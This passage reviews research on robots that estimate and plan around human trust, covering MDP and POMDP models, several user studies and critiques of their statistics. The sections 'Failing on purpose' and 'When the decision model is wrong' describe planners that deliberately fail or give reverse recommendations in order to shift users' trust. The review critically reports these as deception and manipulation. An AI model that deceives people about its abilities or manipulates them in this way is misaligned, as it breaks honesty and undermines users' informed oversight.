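Experiments with real people can test whether an estimate tracks trust. An experimenter could raise users' self-confidence with a course like Paul's in the earlier example, then compare the estimate with users' own trust ratings, which the estimator hasn't seen. If the estimate fell while the ratings stayed level, the estimator would be tracking reliance instead of trust. A staged failure by the robot should lower both the estimate and the ratings. Ratings have their own faults, but a pattern across several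 such changes would be stronger evidence than a single correlation.

Designers who care mainly about results can instead test whether a robot that acts on the trust estimate works better with people than one that ignores it. A robot could pass this test even if the hidden variable it estimates were partly boredom, as long as responding to that variable helped. But it might then fail in a new, less boring job, where the same choices would have different causes.

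## What hidden trust does to a robot's planning

A robot that has estimated its user's trust still has to choose its next action. Planning methods compare actions by their likely consequences, including those several steps ahead. The simplest methods assume that the robot knows the current state of the world, but that state includes the user's trust, which no sensor measures.

### Planning when the state is known

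A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a task as a series of steps. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, give the standard definition:

- a set of states, such as the possible collections of objects still on a table
- a set of actions, such as reaching for the glass
- the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state
- a reward for each step, which expresses how good the result is
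- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The planner searches for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In snakes and ladders, for example, your chance of landing on a square depends on where your counter is now, not on how it got there.

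This assumption fails when a person can stop the robot. Suppose there are two identical glasses on a table. Half of all users let the robot take a glass 86% of the time, and the other half only 5% of the time. A planner that knows only which objects are on the table will use the average, about 45%, for everyone. But if a user let the robot take the first glass, there is about an 82% chance they will let it take the second. If they stopped the robot and moved the first glass themselves, the chance is about 15%. One glass remains in both cases, so the state of the table is not enough to predict what happens next.

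A planner could include the whole history of the session in the state. Chen and colleagues point out that this history can grow arbitrarily long, which makes the planning problem extremely difficult. They assume instead that trust summarises the history, so that two users with different pasts but the same trust will behave alike. This keeps the state small, but the planner can't observe trust directly. It can ignore trust, ask the user about it or estimate it.

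A robot that ignores trust assumes a fixed probability that the user will intervene for each object. Under this assumption, the order in which it picks things up doesn't affect whether the user stops it, so it has no reason to delay picking up the most valuable object, which is the wine glass in Chen and colleagues' task. But a new user has not yet seen the robot succeed at anything, so the start is probably the worst time to reach for the glass.

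### Asking the user every round

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) keeps the ordinary MDP and assumes that the robot can find out how much its user trusts it. In the experiment, a simulated robot ran errands such as fetching coffee. In each round, a supervisor chose between watching the robot and earning extra points by labelling images. The robot had a more accurate map than the supervisor. It could take the route the supervisor expected, which was usually less efficient, or the most efficient route, which looked wrong on the supervisor's map.

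In the model by Zahedi and colleagues, a supervisor's trust in a robot has four levels. An expected route raises trust by one level. A surprising route lowers trust if the supervisor is watching, but raises it otherwise, because the supervisor learns only that the robot reached its goal. The researchers estimate that people watched in 72% of rounds at the lowest level of trust, 52% at the third level and 23% at the highest. Under the resulting policy, the robot took the expected route at the two lower levels and the most efficient route at the two upper ones.

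The researchers recruited 79 people for ten rounds each. After every round, participants answered Muir's four questions, and the average determined the trust level for the next round.

| How the robot chose its route | Average trust in the last round (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| By the user's trust level | 0.74 |
| At random | 0.55 |
| Always the cheapest | 0.39 |

The first group's trust was significantly higher than either other group's. In a fourth group, the robot always took the expected route, and trust rose somewhat faster than in the first group, though not significantly. The robot that adapted to trust had a lower total cost, counting both its routes and the supervisor's time, than the one that always took the expected route.

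These results leave out everyone who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because the researchers thought they had seen too little of it. The published statistics imply that 52 of the 79 participants remained. Excluding the others is a serious weakness in a study of trust, because people who trust a robot have less reason to watch it. At the estimated watching rates, someone who stayed at the highest trust level throughout would have had about an 80% chance of being excluded, compared with less than 1% for someone who stayed at the lowest. Some of those excluded may have skipped watching to earn points for labelling images, rather than because they trusted the robot.

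The exclusions also seem to have affected the groups unequally. The same statistics imply that 8 of the 18 people whose robot always took the expected route were excluded, but only 4 of the 17 whose robot always took the most efficient one. The average for the robot that took the expected route may therefore be too low, because its most satisfied users are missing.

Asking the supervisor is practical here because a round of watching took about three minutes. But an MDP treats the answer as exact. A questionnaire cannot reliably distinguish a supervisor whose answers average 0.49 from one whose answers average 0.51, yet the first gets the expected route and the second gets the surprising one. Zahedi and colleagues suggest a version with hidden trust as the natural next step. They also acknowledge that their model assumes the robot's map is correct, and if the map is wrong, a supervisor who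 has stopped watching will not notice.

### Planning over beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations to the MDP, along with the probability of each observation in each state. The robot holds a belief about the hidden part of the state and updates it after every observation. Its policy assigns an action to each belief rather than to each state.

The robot always knows its own belief, so the problem becomes an MDP again, with beliefs as its states. The value of a belief b is

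V(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a. The sum covers every observation o that might follow, and b′ is the updated belief after that observation. An action can be worthwhile because it earns a reward now, because it changes the user's trust, or because the robot learns something from the user's response that it can use later.

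Planners handle other hidden states in the same way. The 2025 review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* also describes a POMDP that infers a person's intended assembly sequence from the parts and tools they use. An intended sequence is easier to check than trust, because the person usually goes on to carry it out.

### The trust-POMDP

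In Chen and colleagues' trust-POMDP, the state is a pair (x, θ). The robot can observe x, the objects on the table, but not θ, the user's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step until the table is clear, the robot reaches for one object, and the user either lets it continue or stops it and moves the object themselves.

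| Result | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The user intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model has three equations besides these rewards:

trust dynamics: θ(next) = α θ + β + noise

expected success: q = S(g θ + h)

decision model: P(user lets the robot continue) = S(q × reward for success + (1 − q) × reward for failure)

The numbers α and β depend on what just happened, such as a success with a bottle or an intervention on the glass. The user's estimate of the probability that the robot will succeed with the object is q, and g and h differ between objects. S is the logistic function, as in the earlier example of Maria and Paul. Trust therefore affects behaviour by changing q, and the rewards determine how large the effect is.

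Chen and colleagues fitted the model to records from 222 people who did the task online with videos of the robot. The participants rated their trust with Muir's questions before the task and after every object. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it often failed. In the fitted model, successes raise trust and failures lower it, and failures lower it more when trust is high. Interventions leave trust the same or slightly lower.

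The researchers compared this decision model with one in which q stays constant for each object, whatever the user's trust. The log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to what people did, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without. Chen and colleagues conclude that including trust improves prediction, but the gain of 3.03 is small for a model with seven fitted parameters instead of three. A common rule, the Akaike information criterion, requires a gain of at least 1 for each added parameter, or 4 here. One of the added parameters describes only noise in the questionnaire. If it were not counted, the required gain would be 3 and the two models would be practically tied.

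### Why risky actions reveal more

The decision model shows which actions would give the robot the most information about its user. Suppose the user's estimate of success, q, is either 0.9 or 0.5 for every object, and the robot initially considers the two values equally likely. For the glass, the probability that the user lets the robot continue is S(3q − 9(1 − q)). This is S(1.8) = 0.858 if q is 0.9 and S(−3) = 0.047 if q is 0.5.

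| Object | Probability of letting the robot continue, q = 0.9 | Same, q = 0.5 | Ratio | Belief that q = 0.9 if the user lets it continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 0.858 | 0.047 | 18 | 95% |
| Can | 0.802 | 0.269 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Bottle | 0.711 | 0.622 | 1.14 | 53% |

The glass best separates confident users from doubtful ones because nine points are at stake. But dropping it also loses the most points, so a robot that may fail has to weigh what it would learn against the points it could lose.

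The formula is less convincing for bottles. It implies that even a user who is certain the robot will succeed will stop it from taking a bottle 27% of the time, because S(1) is only 0.73. The equation fixes how strongly people respond to one point of reward instead of estimating it from the data.

The model also explains why the robot should not start with the glass. Suppose a new user's q is 0.5 and rises by 0.1 each time the robot moves an object safely. If the robot takes the glass first, the user will probably stop it, and the expected reward for the glass is 0.047 × 3, or 0.14 points. If it first moves the bottles and the can without interruption, q rises to 0.9 and the expected reward for the glass becomes 2.57 points.

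### Tests with people

Chen and colleagues compared a robot that used the trust-POMDP with one that ignored trust. Both robots always succeeded. Participants again filled in the questionnaire, but neither robot used their answers. The robot with the trust-POMDP moved the bottles first and the glass last. The other robot moved the glass first, then the can and then the bottles.

| Reduction in interventions with the trust-POMDP | Online (201 people) | In person (20 people) |
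|---|---|---|
| Can | 54% | 100% |
| Glass | 31% | 71% |

Total reward was significantly higher with the trust-POMDP in both experiments. The in-person result for the glass is less precise than it looks, because each group had only ten people and the 71% reduction in interventions was from seven to two.

Average reported trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, even though people stopped the trust-POMDP robot less often. This is consistent with the model, because trust rose during the task with both robots, but only the trust-POMDP robot waited for it to rise before reaching for the glass. Chen and colleagues add that early successes had a larger effect on trust. People who let the other robot take the glass at the start therefore gained more trust, which offset the effect of other people's interventions.

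The experiments support planning with a model of how trust changes, but they hardly test whether tracking an individual user helps. The researchers did not include a robot programmed to take the bottles first and the glass last for everyone, which would need no estimate of their trust and might have done just as well. Another limitation is that the online participants watched recorded videos. Heron and Lau note that much of the research on trust in robots has relied on scripted behaviour, simulations or robots that a person secretly controls.

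### Failing on purpose

When a robot is likely to fail, its user should sometimes trust it less. Chen and colleagues computed what their planner would do if the robot had a 90% chance of dropping the glass. The expected reward for letting the robot take it is then 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the user should step in. The researchers also reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points and allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object.

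Under the computed policy, the robot reaches for the can first to gather information, because the user's response shows how much they trust it. If the user stops it, their trust is probably low already, and the robot goes for the glass next because it expects them to intervene again. If the user lets it take the can, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to lower their trust and leaves the glass until last.

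This is worthwhile because failing with three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, so the failures only have to make the user at least 12 percentage points more likely to protect the glass. If each bottle were worth a full point, as in the original task, they would have to raise that probability by 38 percentage points.

In 10,000 simulated runs, the policy earned an average of −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues conclude that maximising trust can be harmful when robots fail. This is sound within the model, but they did not test deliberate failure on people.

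The robot lowers the user's trust by giving false evidence about its ability to carry bottles, which a critic could call manipulation. Its defenders could reply that the user does trust it too much with the glass, and shares the benefit if the glass survives. But the user may then carry bottles by hand unnecessarily for weeks. Chen and colleagues' model cannot account for this harm, because it represents trust as one number for the whole robot and ends when the table is clear.

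Deception also undermines the model, because Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. A user who discovers that the robot drops things on purpose has good reason to expect deception. They can no longer tell whether a failure is deliberate, so the robot's real mistakes would be less useful as a warning.

The robot seems to need to deceive the user partly because it has few actions to choose from. It has to reach for every object, and the arm in the experiments cannot speak. If it could leave the glass for the user, it would avoid the likely loss of nine points without changing the user's trust.

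A robot can also reveal its limitations without failing at a task. Lee and colleagues gave a robot a gesture for this in a shopping game with a human partner. The robot could not pick up small sweets, and the human was not allowed to pick up a corrosive cleaning product. The robot hovered over the sweets to communicate its limitation. Its planner earned an extra reward for bringing the user's estimate of the robot's abilities closer to the truth.

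Lee and colleagues recruited 28 people and analysed data from 24. Teams with this robot earned significantly more in the last three of five rounds than teams with a robot that did not model abilities. Participants also reported more trust in this robot at the end. The experiment shows that a planner can correct a user's expectations and still win their trust, but it does not show how much the gesture contributed, because the robots differed in other ways.

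### Asking for help

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) gave a simulated robot a more honest way to deal with low trust. The robot collected objects from shelves and could ask its supervisor to steer the arm. It earned 3 points for a successful collection, 1 for asking for help and none if the supervisor intervened uninvited, and it lost 4 for a failure. It succeeded on 97% of easy tasks and 75% of hard ones.

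The researchers fitted a model with two levels of trust, high and low, to the choices of 33 people. On easy tasks, people almost always let the robot continue, whatever their level of trust. On hard tasks, they let it continue 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% of the time if it was low. When the robot asked for help on a hard task, it sometimes regained people's trust, perhaps because it seemed cautious.

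The planner asked for help on a hard task unless its belief that the user had high trust exceeded about 0.73. The immediate rewards alone give almost the same threshold. If the user does not intervene, a hard attempt earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Allowing for intervention, an attempt is worth 1.18 points with a trusting user and 0.54 with a distrustful one, compared with 1 for asking, so the two options are equal at a belief of 0.73. Looking further ahead therefore hardly changed the rule, although the robot still needed an estimate of trust to apply it.

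Mangalindan and colleagues tested the planner on 20 new people and analysed data from 18. The median score with the planner was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that ignored trust and never asked for help. The difference was statistically significant, and participants reported more trust in the robot that asked.

The comparison does not show how much of this gain came from tracking trust. The researchers compared the planner with a robot that never asked for help, because they estimated that attempting a hard task was worth 1.02 points on average, barely more than the 1 point for asking. A robot that asked for help on every hard task would have been almost as reasonable a comparison. Each session had 20 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, so that robot would have earned 80 points in any session with no failures or interventions on the easy tasks, which at the published rates would be about half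 its sessions. Much of the improvement from 69 to 84 may therefore come from asking for help at all.

### Trust and workload together

Information can raise trust, but it takes time to read. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a POMDP with two hidden variables, trust and workload, each either low or high. Participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen. A robot scanned each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and its recommendations were right 70% of the time.

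The planner chose how much information the robot showed. At the lowest setting, participants saw only the report and recommendation. The medium setting added a bar showing the danger level, and the highest also added seven thermal images. The planner estimated trust from whether participants followed the recommendation, and workload from how long they took to respond.

In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the recommendation 97.87% of the time, and people with low trust reject it 99.71% of the time. The hidden trust state on a given trial is therefore almost the same as the choice on that trial.

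Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, and being caught by gunmen in light armour added another 20. Half the buildings contained gunmen. If the robot recommended light armour, following its advice took 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, longer than the 7 seconds in heavy armour. Someone who knew exactly how reliable the robot was, and saw only its recommendation, should therefore have worn heavy armour every time. The model would record this person's trust as high whenever the robot recommended heavy armour and low whenever it recommended light armour, even though their opinion of the robot never changed.

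Akash and colleagues tested several versions of the planner on 100 people in one experiment and 97 in another. Always showing the images led to the best decisions but the slowest responses. The adaptive versions fell between the lowest and highest settings on both measures, so they did not beat the best fixed setting on either. The planner is still useful for choosing a compromise, because designers can shift the balance by changing how much weight the reward gives to accuracy.

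To save computation, the planner used a shortcut called Q-MDP, which assumes that the hidden state will become visible after the next action. A robot that plans this way accounts for its current uncertainty but never acts in order to learn. It would have no reason to reach for the can to test the person's trust, because it plans as if it will know that trust after its next action, whatever it does.

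### When trust itself is a requirement

Most of these planners use trust only as a means to a higher reward. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lets designers impose conditions on trust directly. In its driving simulator, a car had to visit three junctions in order without the driver's trust falling to the lowest of seven levels. On arrival, the car had to assign at least a 50% probability to the driver's trust being at one of the top two levels. The planner's choice of route affected which pedestrians, obstacles and oncoming trucks the driver would see the car handle.

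In tests with 21 drivers, 85% of the planned routes met the conditions, compared with 77.5% of the shortest routes. Whether a route meets them depends partly on the car's estimate of its driver's trust, so a route could pass because the car overestimated that trust. Even with a correct estimate, the conditions would not guard against overtrust, because they set no upper limit on trust.

### When the decision model is wrong

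A planner uses a decision model to predict how people will respond, so an error in that model can lead it to rate the wrong action as best. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) studied this with simulated users. A robot scans 15 sites for threats and recommends whether its partner should wear protective gear. In the "disuse" model, people with low trust ignore the robot and follow their own judgement, while in the "reverse psychology" model they do the opposite of what it recommends.

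If the robot assumes reverse psychology, a very distrustful user is as useful to it as a very trusting one. To get this user to wear the gear, it recommends not wearing it. When a threat turns up, the recommendation looks wrong and trust falls further, which makes the user even more likely to do the opposite next time. Guo and colleagues call this behaviour manipulative. It results from maximising the reward under that decision model, not from anyone programming it.

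The table gives average mission scores for an accurate robot and users whose trust started at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What distrustful users really do | Robot assumes they do the opposite | Robot assumes they ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the recommendation | −768 | −878 |
| Follow their own judgement | −809 | −711 |

If users really follow their own judgement, the wrong assumption lowers the score by 98 points and leaves their average trust at 0.22 instead of 0.48. When trust starts at 0.67, it lowers the score by only 16 points, because the two models differ mainly in what they predict for distrustful users.

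As a remedy, Guo and colleagues added a reward for recommendations that turn out to be right. The reward shrinks as the mission goes on. When users follow their own judgement, and the robot's model of their decisions is therefore wrong, the reward improves the robot's score from −809 to −763. When users really do the opposite of what the robot recommends, as the model assumes, the reward lowers the score from −768 to −833.

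All of these results come from simulations, and the evidence Guo and colleagues cite for reverse psychology concerns people dealing with other people. A robot could hold a belief over the models as well, so that it doesn't have to choose between them in advance. But it would be slow to learn which model fits, because someone who follows their own judgement will often happen to do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

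### Data and computation

Chen and colleagues' participants rated their trust after every object, but the robot that used the fitted model received no ratings. If a new user's trust changes in an unusual way, the robot can detect this only from the user's interventions. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted their model to choices alone, which avoids the need for ratings, but its hidden variable may be something other than trust.

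Computation is the other constraint. Chen and colleagues' table has 16 possible states, since the three bottles are interchangeable. With seven levels of trust, that makes 112 combinations. If users trusted the robot to different degrees with bottles, cans and glasses, there would be 343 combinations of trust levels, and 5,488 once the states of the table are included. The planner also has to consider how its belief might change as the user responds. If the user can respond in two ways to each object, there are 32 possible sequences of responses for five objects and about a quadrillion for 50.

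No known method solves large POMDPs exactly in a reasonable time, so planners use approximations. Lee and colleagues' planner samples possible futures, and in simulation it handled a shopping task with more than ten billion states. Mangalindan and colleagues note that the need for data and computation often limits the number of states and that most trust models of this type have only two levels.

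A POMDP can also include asking for a rating as one of its actions. The robot would then ask only when the answer was likely to be worth the interruption. In the shelf task, suppose the robot believes with probability 0.73 that the user's trust is high, which makes attempting a hard task and asking for help equally good. If it could learn the user's trust exactly, it would attempt the task with a trusting user and ask a distrustful one for help. This would raise the expected reward for a single task from 1 point to about 1.13, a small gain when a successful collection earns 3. The answer would be worth more if the user's trust stayed the same for several tasks, and less if the rating was noisy.
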